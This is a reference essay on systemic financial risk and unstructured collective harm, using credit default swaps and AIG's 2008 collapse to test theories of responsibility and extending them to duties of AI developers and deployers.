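# Systemic financial risk and AI: whether its lessons apply to diffuse, collective harm

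## Systemic risk, collective harm and the question of transfer

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a connected system spreads and impairs the whole, harming people outside the system. Economists developed the idea for banking. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it from the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system, through academic literature that took shape in the 1980s and 1990s, to the 2008 crisis, after which the European Union wrote the term into its financial law.

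In 2008 a collapse in home-loan markets grew into a worldwide recession. Endörfer reports in *On the Wrongfulness of Bank Contributions to Financial Crises* that 35 million people lost their jobs, more than half of them in developing countries, and that the incomes of 84 million people fell below $1.25 a day. Endörfer stresses that such crises threaten the livelihoods of people who took no part in the transactions behind them.

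People who study artificial intelligence, including Svetlova (2022) in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, are interested in two features of that crisis. Those who built up the risk were mostly not those who suffered most from it, and the harm came from an enormous number of separate transactions, few of which looked dangerous alone. It is unsettled whether the same holds for the firms that build and use advanced AI, and whether the rules that governments wrote for banks would help there, although EU lawmakers have already borrowed the term "systemic risk" for the most capable AI models.

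### Market risk and systemic risk

The European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 to oversee the financial system as a whole. Its founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), as amended in 2019, defines systemic risk in Article 2(c) as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy", whether in a single member country or across the Union, and for the working of the internal market. The real economy is the part that produces and sells goods and services. The definition therefore requires that a disruption within finance could cause damage outside it, so the failure of a bank that harms only its own shareholders does not qualify, however large their losses.

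People take on ordinary market risk when they make a deal, whereas systemic risk reaches people who made no such deal. In *Luck, Justice and Systemic Financial Risk*, Linarelli illustrates ordinary market risk with a house buyer, who accepts that the price may fall and stands to gain if it rises.

The same purchase can carry both kinds of risk. When a buyer and a lender take a chance on the price of a single house, the risk is their own. If millions of buyers and lenders do so at once with borrowed money, a fall in house prices can bring down lenders that everyone else depends on for credit. Linarelli describes the result as a tragedy of the commons, the economists' term for a situation in which acts that benefit each person individually together lead to ruin.

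Systemic risk is different from "systematic" risk, which is the term Hałaj and Hipp use in *Decomposing Systemic Risk* for risk that investors can't remove by spreading their money over many assets. An investor can face a lot of systematic risk even while the financial system is working well.

### Costs and risks that fall on others

Economists have an older and wider term, externality, for a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. Externalities can also be beneficial, but those matter less here. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, notes that these side effects are often tiny, and that large ones are among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. In the textbook example, which W. W. Norton's *What Are Externalities, and How Do They Affect Markets?* describes, drivers typically count only their own travel costs and leave out the air pollution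 they cause.

Systemic risk is an awkward kind of externality, because for most of its life it is only a chance of harm. A bank that lends recklessly for five years may hurt no one in those five years. What it does to outsiders in the meantime is risk imposition: it exposes them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm then occurs. One way to put a size on this is to discount the harm by its probability. On Linarelli's figures, a 50% chance of losing $100,000 weighs as much as a certain loss of $50,000 for a person who cares only about the average outcome:

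0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000

Philosophers disagree about whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm. Endörfer takes no side and assumes only that there is some reason to count imposing a risk as wrong, which other considerations may outweigh. Svetlova goes further and places the moral problem more in the build-up of risk than in the eventual damage. If only actual damage counts, nobody has a complaint until the crisis arrives, and by then the firms responsible may be unable to pay for it.

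Originator-victim asymmetry means that those who create a risk, and gain from it, are mostly not those who bear the harm. Svetlova gives the example of a Spanish farmer who has never invested in shares but loses income after the stock markets crash in New York and London. The farmer had no say in the trades and could hardly have insured against their effects. Originators can lose too, as shareholders of failed banks did in 2008.

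An externality need not be this lopsided. Drivers breathe their own fumes along with everyone else in the city, so the asymmetry in traffic is fairly weak, though it is stronger for a cyclist. When a single factory poisons the well of the next village, the asymmetry is strong, because it is very clear who caused the harm and who suffered it. Asymmetry and the number of contributors can therefore vary independently.

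### Harm with a plan and harm without one

Suppose the seven directors of a chemical company have voted unanimously to release untreated waste into a river. No single vote was decisive, because the motion would still have passed six to one if any one director had opposed it. Yet few people would accept that as an excuse. The directors met, they had a procedure for deciding, and each of them meant to take part in the decision, which makes this a case of structured collective harm.

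Kutz (2010), in *Problematic Accountability*, argues that members of a joint undertaking are answerable for it because they intended to take part, whether or not their own share altered the outcome. He applies this even to the crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War. The account is harder to apply to pollution from many small sources. Individual polluters, like individual bomber crews, make no significant difference to the damage, but people driving to work, for example, are not taking part in a common act of polluting. Kutz calls cases of this kind unstructured collective harms.

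The term has since come into general use among philosophers. *Whose Fault Is It?* (2023), a paper on how to share responsibility for global warming and similar problems, defines a harm as collective if it arises from the acts of several agents or from interactions among them, and as unstructured if those agents neither coordinate nor intend to cause it. Kahn (2023) offers a more exact test in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*. The contributors must lack both a shared mechanism for making decisions and the looser sense of "we are doing this together" that unites an informal group. The badness of the outcome must also exceed the sum of the wrongs that could be attributed to the separate acts.

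That last condition matters because nearly every event has many causes. Kahn imagines a terrorist's bomb killing students in a lecture hall. An administrator assigned the room, a lecturer sent the students there, and the students went. All of them contributed to the deaths, but the terrorist is clearly the one responsible. A harm is unstructured only if none of its many contributors stands out as the person who did it. Kahn's examples include systemic risk in financial markets and gentrification, where no single newcomer prices the old residents out of a district.

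Real cases often combine the two forms. Within a bank, the board sets the lending policy, which is clearly a structured decision. Across banks, several hundred boards may each choose the same policy because they find it profitable, without any agreement between them. The answer to whether "the banks" caused a crisis together can therefore depend on whether one looks within firms or between them, and the same will be true of AI companies.

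### Rules for each firm and rules for the whole

A banking system can be unsafe even if every bank in it is safe. Bank regulators long assumed otherwise, and a small calculation with invented figures shows the flaw in that assumption.

A bank owns $100 million of bonds, which it bought with $95 million of borrowed money and $5 million of its own capital. Its supervisor requires capital of at least 5% of assets. The bonds then lose 1% of their value. The bank's assets are now worth $99 million, but it still owes $95 million, so its capital has fallen to $4 million, or about 4% of assets. With that much capital, it can hold no more than $80 million of assets. It therefore sells $19 million of bonds and uses the money to repay debt, which brings it back to 5%. If only one bank does this, the sale will barely affect the price of the bonds.

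Suppose fifty banks own the same bonds. If all fifty take the same prudent step in the same week, $950 million of bonds comes up for sale while the usual buyers are busy selling. If the price then drops by another 1%, each bank's remaining $80 million shrinks to $79.2 million and its capital to $3.2 million. That capital supports only $64 million of assets, so each bank must sell a further $15.2 million, and the price falls again. Each bank was trying to make itself safe, and none broke a rule or gambled, but together they drove down the price of the bonds they all owned. Economists call it a fire sale when firms under pressure have to sell an asset for much less than it is worth, and Endörfer counts fire sales among the central ways in which systemic risk spreads.

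The 5% requirement in the example is a microprudential rule, one that keeps individual firms sound. Macroprudential rules address risk that builds up across firms, either through the links between them or because they all do the same thing. A macroprudential supervisor would want to know how many banks own these bonds and who would be left to buy if they all sold. She would be looking for a common exposure, which arises when many firms depend on the same asset, supplier or model and so can fail together. The European Systemic Risk Board has this kind of task. Under EU regulation, it identifies and ranks systemic risks, issues warnings and recommends remedies.

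### Developers and deployers

Developers and deployers could both be originators of risk from AI. Developers are organisations, such as OpenAI or Google, that build AI models. Deployers are organisations or people that use them, such as a bank that assesses loan applications with a model or an employer that uses one to sort job applicants. Some companies do both. There are only a few frontier developers, which build the most capable models of their time, but there are very many deployers, most of which have no contact with one another.

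The difference in number affects the comparison with finance. A deployer is much like the driver in traffic, one of many whose separate choices have little effect, but it is much less clear that a frontier developer is. Hacker and colleagues point out that a single model can underlie hundreds of applications, so a bias in its outputs appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Deciding to release such a model is more like the vote of the chemical company's board than like a drive to work. The developer can reply that a rival would soon have released something similar, so its own restraint would have changed little. Even if that is true, it bears only on whether the release was decisive, since people at the developer still met and decided to release the model.

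Developers and deployers are also likely to know different things. A developer can test a model before anyone else sees it. A small firm that rents the model sees only the results of its own use, and generally cannot find out how many others rely on the same model.

### Four questions for every case

This reference uses the same four questions for each case, so that cases as different as a stock-market crash and a hiring algorithm can be compared. The questions draw on the literature above, but the set was devised for this reference and is not an established test.

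1. Are those who create the risk other than those who bear it?
2. Does the harm come from many unplanned acts, none of them decisive?
3. Could the contributors have known?
4. By what links does the harm spread?

The second question has two parts, whether the acts are planned and whether each one is decisive, and the answers can differ. The directors' votes were planned but not individually decisive. A handful of AI developers, acting without agreement with each other, could produce unplanned acts that are each large enough to be decisive. Such a case would share some features of unstructured collective harm without being an instance of it, and Kutz's difficulty about the lone polluter would not arise in the same form.

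Linarelli's standard for knowledge is the one lawyers use for negligence, "knew or should have known". Svetlova adds that an actor should have known only what it could have known. An actor may inquire with care and still fail to learn how its algorithm will interact with everyone else's, and it is not at fault for that ignorance. It is unclear whether the experts of 2008 were at fault by this test. When Queen Elizabeth II asked why no one had seen the crisis coming, a gathering at the British Academy blamed a "failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" (quoted in Schuppert, 2020, *Ethical Guidance for Systemic Risk*). The word "failure" suggests that they could have done better, but because the failure was collective, it is hard to say which of them should have.

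Kahn and Svetlova disagree partly because they have different kinds of knowledge in mind. Drivers know that exhaust fumes damage health, but not whose lungs their own trip will affect, if anyone's. Kahn, who treats harms of this type as foreseeable, means the general knowledge that an activity does damage, while Svetlova is mostly concerned with the ability to trace one's own contribution to an outcome. Contributors can have the general knowledge without being able to trace their own part, and that knowledge may be enough to give them a duty to support some common rule, even where it is too little to convict any one of them of causing the damage.

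The links matter most for the question of transfer, and in finance they are fairly well mapped. Capponi's *Systemic Risk Survey* names two main channels between financial institutions. One is counterparty risk, the danger that a firm on the other side of a loan or contract will not pay. The other is the interaction of balance sheets, as in the example of the fifty banks and their bonds. Hałaj and Hipp add that funding can dry up through sentiment alone, when one bank's trouble frightens lenders into withdrawing from others. They also distinguish contagion, in which one firm's problem spreads to others, from common exposure, in which the same shock hits all of them.

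Some of these tools can be used outside finance. Moallemi, who devised a mathematical measure of systemic risk with Chen and Iyengar, says in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk* that it suits any system in which the risk lies in the collective behaviour of a set of agents, such as an electrical grid. But rules are harder to transfer than measures. A capital requirement works because supervisors can count a bank's capital and because the losses it has to absorb are financial. Hacker and colleagues observe that finance has relatively well-defined parameters of this sort, whereas AI systems have opaque components and more feedback among them. If harm from AI spreads because hundreds of applications rely on one faulty model, a cash reserve at each deployer might help to compensate the victims, but it would not stop the fault from reaching all the applications at once.

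## Credit default swaps in the crisis of 2008

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular borrower fails to repay. Banks began to use these contracts in the 1990s to protect themselves against bad loans, and by 2007 the contracts in force had a combined face value of about $62 trillion. They make a good first case for the four questions. Most of the individual contracts were legal and unremarkable, yet in September 2008 the US government decided it could not risk the failure of one company that had sold too many of them.

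### How a swap works

Suppose a bank holds a $10 million bond and worries that the company that issued it will default. The bank buys protection from a seller for 0.2% a year, or $20,000. If the company repays its debt, the seller keeps the fees and the contract lapses. If the company defaults, the seller owes the bank whatever part of the $10 million the bank cannot recover from the company. If the bank recovers 40%, the seller pays $6 million.

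Swaps differ from ordinary insurance in two ways that mattered in 2008. Anyone can buy a swap on a bond they do not own, whereas people cannot normally insure a neighbour's house. Buyers can therefore use swaps to bet on a default, and the swaps on a bond can add up to more than the bond's value. Many swaps also require the seller to give the buyer collateral (cash or safe securities held as a guarantee) whenever the market price of the insured bond falls. The seller may then need a lot of cash even if nobody has defaulted.

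Now take a seller with $50 million of capital that insures $10 billion of similar bonds at the same fee (the figures are invented). Its yearly income is

0.002 × $10 billion = $20 million

which is a return of 40% on its capital. This need not look reckless. If the $10 billion consists of 1,000 bonds, and each has a 0.2% chance of default that is independent of the others, the seller should expect about two defaults a year. Those would cost it $12 million, well under its income, and fifty defaults in one year would be all but impossible.

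The calculation fails if the bonds are alike in a way that the seller has overlooked. Suppose that 5% of them default together and the holders recover 40%:

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million in default

0.60 × $500 million = $300 million owed

The seller's owners lose all $50 million they put in, but that is only a sixth of the damage. Other people lose the remaining $250 million.

Limited liability also changes which risks are worth taking. Assume that every year ends in one of two ways: either nothing defaults and the owners take out $20 million, or 5% of the bonds default and the owners lose $50 million. If p is the chance of the bad year, the owners gain on average as long as

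20 × (1 − p) > 50 × p

which holds for any p below about 29%. Owners who had to pay the whole $300 million themselves would need

20 × (1 − p) > 300 × p

which holds only below about 6%. At any chance between 6% and 29%, selling the swaps makes sense for the owners only because somebody else would carry most of the loss.

At first the loss falls on the buyers, who chose to deal with the seller and could have asked about its capital. In *Zur Auferlegung systemischer Finanzrisiken* ("On the imposition of systemic financial risks"), Schuppert distinguishes risk shifting, in which the parties to a transaction divide its possible gains and losses unequally, from the imposition of risk on outsiders. The missing $250 million is a shifted risk as long as only the buyers bear it. It becomes an imposed risk if the buyers are banks and they respond by cutting off credit to firms that had no dealings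 with the seller.

### AIG

AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of the American insurance group AIG, sold credit default swaps on more than $500 billion of assets. About $78 billion of these assets were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) backed by several kinds of debt. A CDO is a bundle of debts, often mortgage bonds, that a bank divides into slices so that some investors take the first losses and others the last. AIG mostly insured "super-senior" slices, which would lose money only if very many borrowers defaulted together.

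Almost everyone involved thought this could not happen, because good loans in one region would offset a slump in another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that investigated the crisis for the US government, found that borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit records) were common. Hyman Minsky, the economist whose theory of crises Endörfer adopts, had described loans that borrowers can repay only if the asset behind them keeps rising in price. A household that needs to refinance against a more valuable house every two years has such a loan, and when prices stop rising, all such households are in trouble at once. Insuring a thousand bonds made of these loans therefore comes close to making the same bet on house prices a thousand times.

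According to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), AIG executives told the Commission that by 2005 they had grown increasingly concerned about the share of subprime mortgages behind the swaps. The subsidiary still sold another $36 billion of swaps that year. Between September 2005 and July 2006 it completed 37 deals, one of them on a CDO that was 93% subprime.

US legislation had barred state insurance regulators from supervising credit default swaps, although the swaps resembled insurance. *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (Insurance Journal, 2011) reports the Commission's finding that if regulators had been able to treat the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to keep adequate capital reserves and could not have signed contracts that called for collateral.

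Those collateral clauses caused much of the damage. In July 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion from AIG because the market value of the insured slices had dropped. In the invented example, a 4% fall in the price of the $10 billion of bonds would let buyers demand $400 million from a seller with $50 million, even if no bond had defaulted. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, AIG owed more collateral not only if the CDOs lost value but also if its own condition got worse. By August 2008 the rating agencies were warning of a downgrade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that a downgrade would have set off large new collateral calls, and that AIG had few credit lines to meet them. Creditors' fear that a company in this position will fail can therefore cause it to fail.

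Besides selling swaps, AIG lent out securities that belonged to its insurance subsidiaries, took cash in return and put much of the cash into mortgage bonds. It then had to repay the borrowers when they wanted their cash back. By 16 September 2008, the swaps and the securities lending had together produced losses of roughly $50 billion. Credit default swaps were therefore only part of the cause of AIG's collapse, although both activities were bets on the same housing market.

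One day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80% in the company. The support grew to about $180 billion, according to Life Insurance International. Part of it went to the swap buyers. The New York Fed lent money to a special company, which bought the insured CDOs from the swap buyers, who agreed in exchange to end the swaps. Together with the collateral they had already collected, the buyers received roughly the full face value of their CDOs, so the firms that had chosen to rely on AIG lost very little on these contracts.

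### From the rescue to jobs and public budgets

When the Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, it reported a gain of $22.7 billion on the government's combined commitment of $182 billion. The rescue exposed taxpayers to a large risk for four years but had no direct cost to them in the end, so it can't be the main way the crisis harmed the public.

The recession cost much more. Banks that had lost money on housing, or feared that their trading partners had, lent less to everybody. Firms that could not borrow cut jobs. US unemployment rose from 5% in December 2007 to 10% in October 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Tax receipts fell while spending on benefits and stimulus rose, and the federal deficit grew from about $459 billion in fiscal year 2008 to $1.4 trillion in 2009.

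No one can say how many of these job losses AIG's swaps caused. The rescue prevented AIG from defaulting, but the recession came anyway because housing losses had spread far beyond one company. The damage would probably have been worse if AIG had failed, but no one can observe what would have happened. The unemployment and poverty figures therefore measure the harm from the whole crisis, to which the swaps contributed.

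Schuppert attributes much of the social cost to the political response, and calls the European austerity that followed, in which governments cut public spending, disastrous for social policy. A bank might argue that finance ministers closed the clinics, which is only partly fair because, as Schuppert also recounts, ministers were reacting to a government debt crisis that the banking crisis had turned into.

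### Who paid

Moellendorf (2021), in *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology*, follows the crisis from the American mortgage market into poor countries. Foreign investors withdrew, so net private capital flows to developing countries in 2009 were nearly 70% below their 2007 peak. Borrowing costs rose five- to sixfold. Migrants who had lost work sent about 6% less money home, which matters a great deal in countries where remittances are the largest source of foreign income. Customers in rich countries bought fewer of the developing world's exports. Growth in emerging and developing economies dropped from 8.1% in 2008 to 1.2% in 2009.

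Endörfer takes the figure of 35 million lost jobs from a 2009 publication of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The figure is an estimate from the middle of the crisis, well before a final count was possible. Of the 35 million, 19.1 million were in developing countries.

The poverty figure is less secure. Endörfer cites the World Bank (2010) for 84 million people pushed below $1.25 a day, while Moellendorf quotes a World Bank report from the same year for "some 64 million more people". The 64 million was a forecast for the end of 2010, measured against the poverty the Bank thought there would have been without a crisis. Unless the gap of 20 million is explained, the lower figure is safer because it is quoted directly from the Bank. Both figures depend heavily on assumptions about growth. Moellendorf also quotes a World Bank estimate that each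 percentage point of lost growth traps 20 million people in poverty, which would give about 140 million for the seven-point fall in 2009.

The crisis also harmed people's health. The Bank's report estimated that between 30,000 and 50,000 children in sub-Saharan Africa may have died of malnutrition in 2009 as a result. Endörfer cites research by Maruthappu and colleagues, who estimated more than 250,000 additional deaths from cancer. That figure also depends on an assumption about how many people would have died without the crisis.

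In their working paper *Towards a Normative Theory of Systemic (Financial) Risk*, Baker, Schuppert and Cullen (2020) write that the harm often falls disproportionately on the most vulnerable, such as the people in these statistics, who have the "least means to protect themselves", in a passage that Svetlova quotes. They compare how far people lose the ability to lead a secure and healthy life and to improve their position, rather than how much money they lose. A trader who loses $5 million of a $20 million fortune has lost more money than a garment worker who loses a job paying $1,500 a year, but the trader can still pay for food and a doctor.

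The claim is plausible. Moellendorf's reason is that people are vulnerable when their whole income depends on exports, foreign investment or money from relatives abroad, and they have no legal right to other support if it stops. The evidence for richer countries is thinner. Rebuilding Macroeconomics' *The Need for a Normative Theory of Systemic Risk* describes a plan by the research project behind the working paper to chart the effects on the poorest 30% in the United States and Britain, rather than results.

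### Originators who lost and victims who had gained

The firms that caused the crisis also suffered the greatest losses on CDOs. They included the banks that had arranged the CDOs, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and guarantors such as AIG. These firms had believed their own models and kept the slices they thought safest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how Merrill and the others were left with growing amounts of these slices as the market turned. The government took most of AIG from its shareholders, and many bank employees who had never worked with mortgage bonds lost their jobs.

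This makes it hard to describe the crisis simply as a gamble with other people's money. The seller in the invented example takes risks because it knows it can lose only $50 million, while a bank that fills its own balance sheet with the product it has been selling has probably misjudged the risk. The difference matters for policy because a rule that makes firms keep part of the risk they create will not deter a firm that sees no risk.

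Most large investors hold diversified portfolios. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2013) points out that when a systemically important firm fails, these investors lose on the rest of their portfolio as well as on their shares in that firm, so their interests diverge from those of its managers. An AIG shareholder with a broad pension fund thus owned part of the firm that caused the harm and also suffered from it. Managers could face a different balance of gains and losses. Life Insurance International reports that Joseph Cassano, the former head of AIG Financial Products, received a consulting fee of $1 million a month until as late as September 2008. Prosecutors did not charge him, and he has defended his conduct.

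Borrowers both contributed to the crisis and were harmed by it. Moellendorf describes a homeowner who takes out a second mortgage to pay off her credit cards and later can neither repay nor refinance. Easy credit had helped her for a while, and her default was one of the millions that brought down the bonds. She was also among the people the crisis hurt most directly, and it would be strange to hold her responsible for poverty in Bangladesh.

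Some people also gained from the aftermath. Moellendorf cites the economist Emmanuel Saez's estimate that the richest 1% of Americans received 91% of the growth in incomes between 2009 and 2012. Many of them had nothing to do with mortgage bonds. So the asymmetry is real, but people don't divide neatly into guilty bankers and innocent bystanders. It is clearest between the bankers and people in poor countries who had gained nothing from the boom, and much weaker among those who borrowed, lent and invested in American housing.

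### Moggia's three problems

In *Moral Responsibility for Systemic Financial Risk*, Jakob Moggia (2019) uses the trade in credit default swaps to test theories of business ethics. He argues that a good theory must address three problems: the trade exposes outsiders to risk, the harm it leads to is collective and unstructured, and the participants know little about the effects of their actions.

Credit default swaps imposed risk on outsiders from the first sale. When AIG sold a swap on subprime debt in 2005, many outsiders became more exposed to a crisis, although none was worse off that day.

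Thousands of firms and millions of households contributed to the crisis without a common plan, and it would have happened without the contribution of almost any single one. This is the problem of unstructured collective harm, and philosophers disagree on whether a contribution of that kind can be wrong at all. AIG fits this description badly. It had sold protection on more than half a trillion dollars of assets, the US government thought that its failure alone could endanger the financial system, and its managers made their decisions jointly within one organisation.

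Knowledge was also unevenly spread. A bank that bought a swap from AIG could not see how many others had done so, and a mortgage broker in Ohio could hardly have foreseen the effect on remittances to Honduras. But AIG executives had doubts by 2005, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that supervisors had recognised early that CDOs and swaps could concentrate risk instead of spreading it; the supervisors reacted weakly. Limited knowledge is a reasonable excuse for most contributors to the crisis, but less so for those at the centre of the market.

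Moggia argues that two leading theories of business ethics have serious shortcomings in dealing with these problems. Under stakeholder theory, which the management scholar R. Edward Freeman popularized in the 1980s, managers should consider everyone who affects the firm or is affected by it, not only shareholders. Under Integrative Social Contracts Theory, which Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed in the 1990s, communities such as industries may set their own ethical norms, provided members consent to them and the norms respect a few universal principles.

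According to Svetlova, such theories struggle because they establish responsibility through a clear connection between an agent and an outcome. This normally means that the agent intended the outcome, knew about it or could control it. A swap trader in 2005 would have had difficulty applying either theory. Under stakeholder theory, she would have had to consider the people her trade affected. She could have listed AIG's customers and staff, but nobody yet knew who would lose their jobs in 2009. If she had included everyone a financial crisis might affect, the list would have covered most of the world and would not have helped her decide anything.

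Under a social contract approach, the trader would look to the norms of swap dealers. The dealers had consented to those norms, but the garment worker had not. The approach's universal principles are supposed to protect outsiders like her. A principle against serious harm to the innocent would seem to apply, but the trader cannot tell from it whether this swap, which makes a crisis more likely by some tiny and unknown amount, is forbidden.

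### Young's social connection model

Moggia prefers what he calls pluralist connection models, which he takes from political theory. These models accept that people can be tied to an injustice in more than one way, and that each tie can give them duties. The best-known connection model comes from the American philosopher Iris Marion Young, who was thinking mainly of sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt made in a sweatshop neither hires nor mistreats anyone.

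Young contrasts two ideas of responsibility. Under one, the liability model, people look back for the person whose act or culpable failure to act caused the harm, to punish that person or obtain compensation. Courts mostly work this way, and it suits cases with a clear culprit. Prosecutors rarely used it after 2008, although Moellendorf sees some evidence that individuals were liable for the crisis.

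Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to a structure with unjust results shares responsibility for it, even if they did nothing blameworthy. This responsibility is a forward-looking duty to join with others in changing the structure to make its results less unjust. To decide who should do how much, Young suggests considering how much power people have over the process, how much they benefit from it, what interest they have in changing it, and how easily they can act with others.

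This deals with Moggia's problems fairly well. Nobody needs to show that one swap made the difference, and a contributor who could not have foreseen the crisis can still have a duty to help prevent the next one. A court can still hold an individual liable for fraud while everyone else in the market shares the forward-looking duty.

Moellendorf accepts Young's criticism of the liability model but doubts her replacement, because he finds it hard to say who counts as a contributor. If contributors are the people who follow the rules of the mortgage market, her model leaves out borrowers who defaulted, since they broke their contracts. If contributors include everyone who responds to the rules in any way, workers who strike against bad conditions become responsible for those conditions. He therefore defines contributors as everyone who acts in a role the institutions assign, except those trying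 to change the rules.

Moellendorf has a more serious objection about victims. A poor cocoa farmer who sells to the world market takes part in the system that transmits crises, so on Young's view the farmer shares the duty to reform it. Young insists that she is not accusing the farmer. But people who neglect a real duty deserve some blame, and Moellendorf thinks the model nearly implies that the poor are to blame for not fighting hard enough against their own poverty. He instead considers responsibility based on benefit, which would assign the duty to those who profited, and a general duty of justice that binds everyone.

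The objection is strong against a model that counts only contribution. It has less force against a pluralist model that also weighs power and benefit, because the farmer has very little of either, while AIG and the large banks had plenty of both. The pluralist model's weakness is that contribution, power and benefit can conflict, as they do for a hard-up homeowner who contributed a lot and gained a little. The model then needs some way of ranking them, and people with an interest in the answer will rank them differently.

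The same reasoning can apply to firms that do business indirectly. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* (Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling, 2021) discusses outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based platforms, where companies have close ties short of employment or ownership. An AI developer has this kind of tie to a deployer that rents its model. The developer sets the terms of use, earns money from each use and can change the model at any time, although it does not choose which job applicants the deployer rejects.

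### Five duties and their counterparts in AI

Moggia uses the connection approach to derive obligations for financial institutions in five areas. The corresponding obligations for AI developers below are an extrapolation from his list.

1. Institutions should manage their own risk profile. For AIG this would have meant insuring much less housing debt, or holding far more cash against it. An AI developer would test each model for dangerous abilities and faults, and hold back any model whose risks it could not control.
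2. They should remedy some of the harm that crises cause, even where no one can trace a given loss to a given firm. An AI developer would pay into a fund for people harmed by AI, including those who never used its products.
3. They should support better methods of finding out about systemic risk. A shared register of swaps, for example, would have shown buyers how much protection AIG had already sold. An AI developer would give outside researchers access to its models and to records of how people use them, so that someone could notice effects that are invisible to each deployer.
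4. They should curb the transmission and amplification of initial losses. Swap dealers could have avoided clauses that demanded the most cash from a seller at its weakest moment. An AI developer would keep a way to warn all its deployers of a fault at once, and to repair or withdraw the model without leaving them with nothing that works.
5. They should instigate structural reforms. Banks could have asked for supervision of swaps before 2008. An AI developer would press for binding rules that cover its competitors and itself.

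Some of these duties are easier than others for a firm to fulfill alone. AIG could have stopped selling swaps in 2005 on its own, and an AI developer can delay a release, though both would lose business to rivals. A register of swaps or AI incidents is useless if only one firm reports to it. The duty to remedy "some of the harms" is the vaguest because it doesn't specify how much each firm owes, and it is of little use once a firm is bankrupt.

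The duty to start reforms creates a conflict of interest for the largest banks and AI developers. They have the most power to change the rules, so on Young's approach they have the largest share of this duty. But a firm that campaigns for regulation also helps to shape it, and may well favour requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. Schuppert puts more responsibility on the state. In his view, it has a duty to protect citizens from foreseeable harm of this kind and a duty of care in supervising those who might cause it. By that standard, the supervisors who saw before the crisis that swaps could concentrate risk but did little about it failed in their duty.

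## The Harmless Torturers: is a small contribution to a collective harm wrong?

Young's model gives contributors a duty to help repair a harmful system, but it leaves open whether they did wrong by contributing. A bank that made one risky loan among millions can argue that the crisis would have come anyway. This argument makes unstructured collective harm, one of Moggia's three problems, so difficult. Philosophers often test the argument with a thought experiment from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

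### Parfit's torturers and Endörfer's banks

In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but after all thousand he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks they are clearly acting wrongly. Ghotbi (2020), in *The Moral Mathematics and Responsibilities of Financial Crises*, quotes his reason: "they together impose great suffering on a thousand victims".

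Endörfer applies a single-victim version of the case to banks. In his Land Loan example, Credit Bank, a medium-sized bank, lends $1 million to GTA Inc., a car-parts supplier already deep in debt, and takes land as security. The land earns GTA nothing, so the bank is counting on its price to rise. The loan makes Credit Bank very slightly more likely to fail to meet its own payments. Many other banks make similar loans, and together these loans cause a financial crisis. Endörfer argues that if each torturer has a reason not to press the button, each bank has a reason not to make the loan.

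Endörfer concedes that banks differ from the torturers. The torturers all contribute equally, whereas a large bank adds more risk than a small one and so has a stronger reason to hold back. Financial firms also have different businesses and interests, and some add to the risk in ways other than lending, such as designing bad products. The most important difference is that pressing the button does no good, while credit pays for houses and factories. Someone might therefore argue that the benefits of heavy lending outweigh the harm of an occasional crisis. Endörfer suspects this is implausible, though he notes that mainstream economists seem to have believed it before 2008.

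Parfit also supposes that each torturer knows what the others are doing. In Ghotbi's version, each believes that he alone is pressing a button and that nobody will feel a thing. The victims are in the same agony, but she sees no clear ground for calling each torturer's act wrong. In her view, most of the employees who traded mortgage securities before 2008 were in this position, because they could not see market-wide data and had no reason to look for it. She would blame their firms, which could see more of the market and had reason to check. This excuse fits a junior trader well, but she extends it to most chief executives and directors too, which is harder to accept because AIG's executives were worried about subprime mortgages by 2005.

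### The no-difference objection

Suppose that Credit Bank does know what other banks are doing. Its managers can still argue that their loan changed nothing, so nobody has a complaint against them. The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave a well-known version of this objection in a 2005 essay on climate change, where he doubts that one person's Sunday drive in a fuel-hungry car harms anyone. Endörfer accepts that if a loan has no causal connection to the crisis, there seems to be no reason to refuse it. He doesn't try to refute the objection, but assumes that some philosophical account will connect each contribution to the harm. His argument about banks therefore depends on such an account succeeding.

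A common reply is "What if everyone did that?" Linarelli points out that this question cannot show that everyone should refrain. Some number of risky mortgages may do no damage and help poor buyers a great deal, even though a vast number would be ruinous. Another reply is to hold each contributor responsible for an equal share of the total harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects this with a counterexample from Parfit. Five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each could claim five lives as her share, the fifth could justify staying with the group even though she could have left and saved someone else, who now dies.

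### The chance of being decisive

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an act make it right or wrong, so he can't simply set the objection aside. His reply is that a contributor seldom knows that her act will make no difference. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate whenever he has sold 25. Of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on the order, and one causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who does not know which she is has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths:

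1/25 × 25 = 1

On average, then, buying one chicken costs the life of one chicken, just as if the butcher telephoned the farm after every sale.

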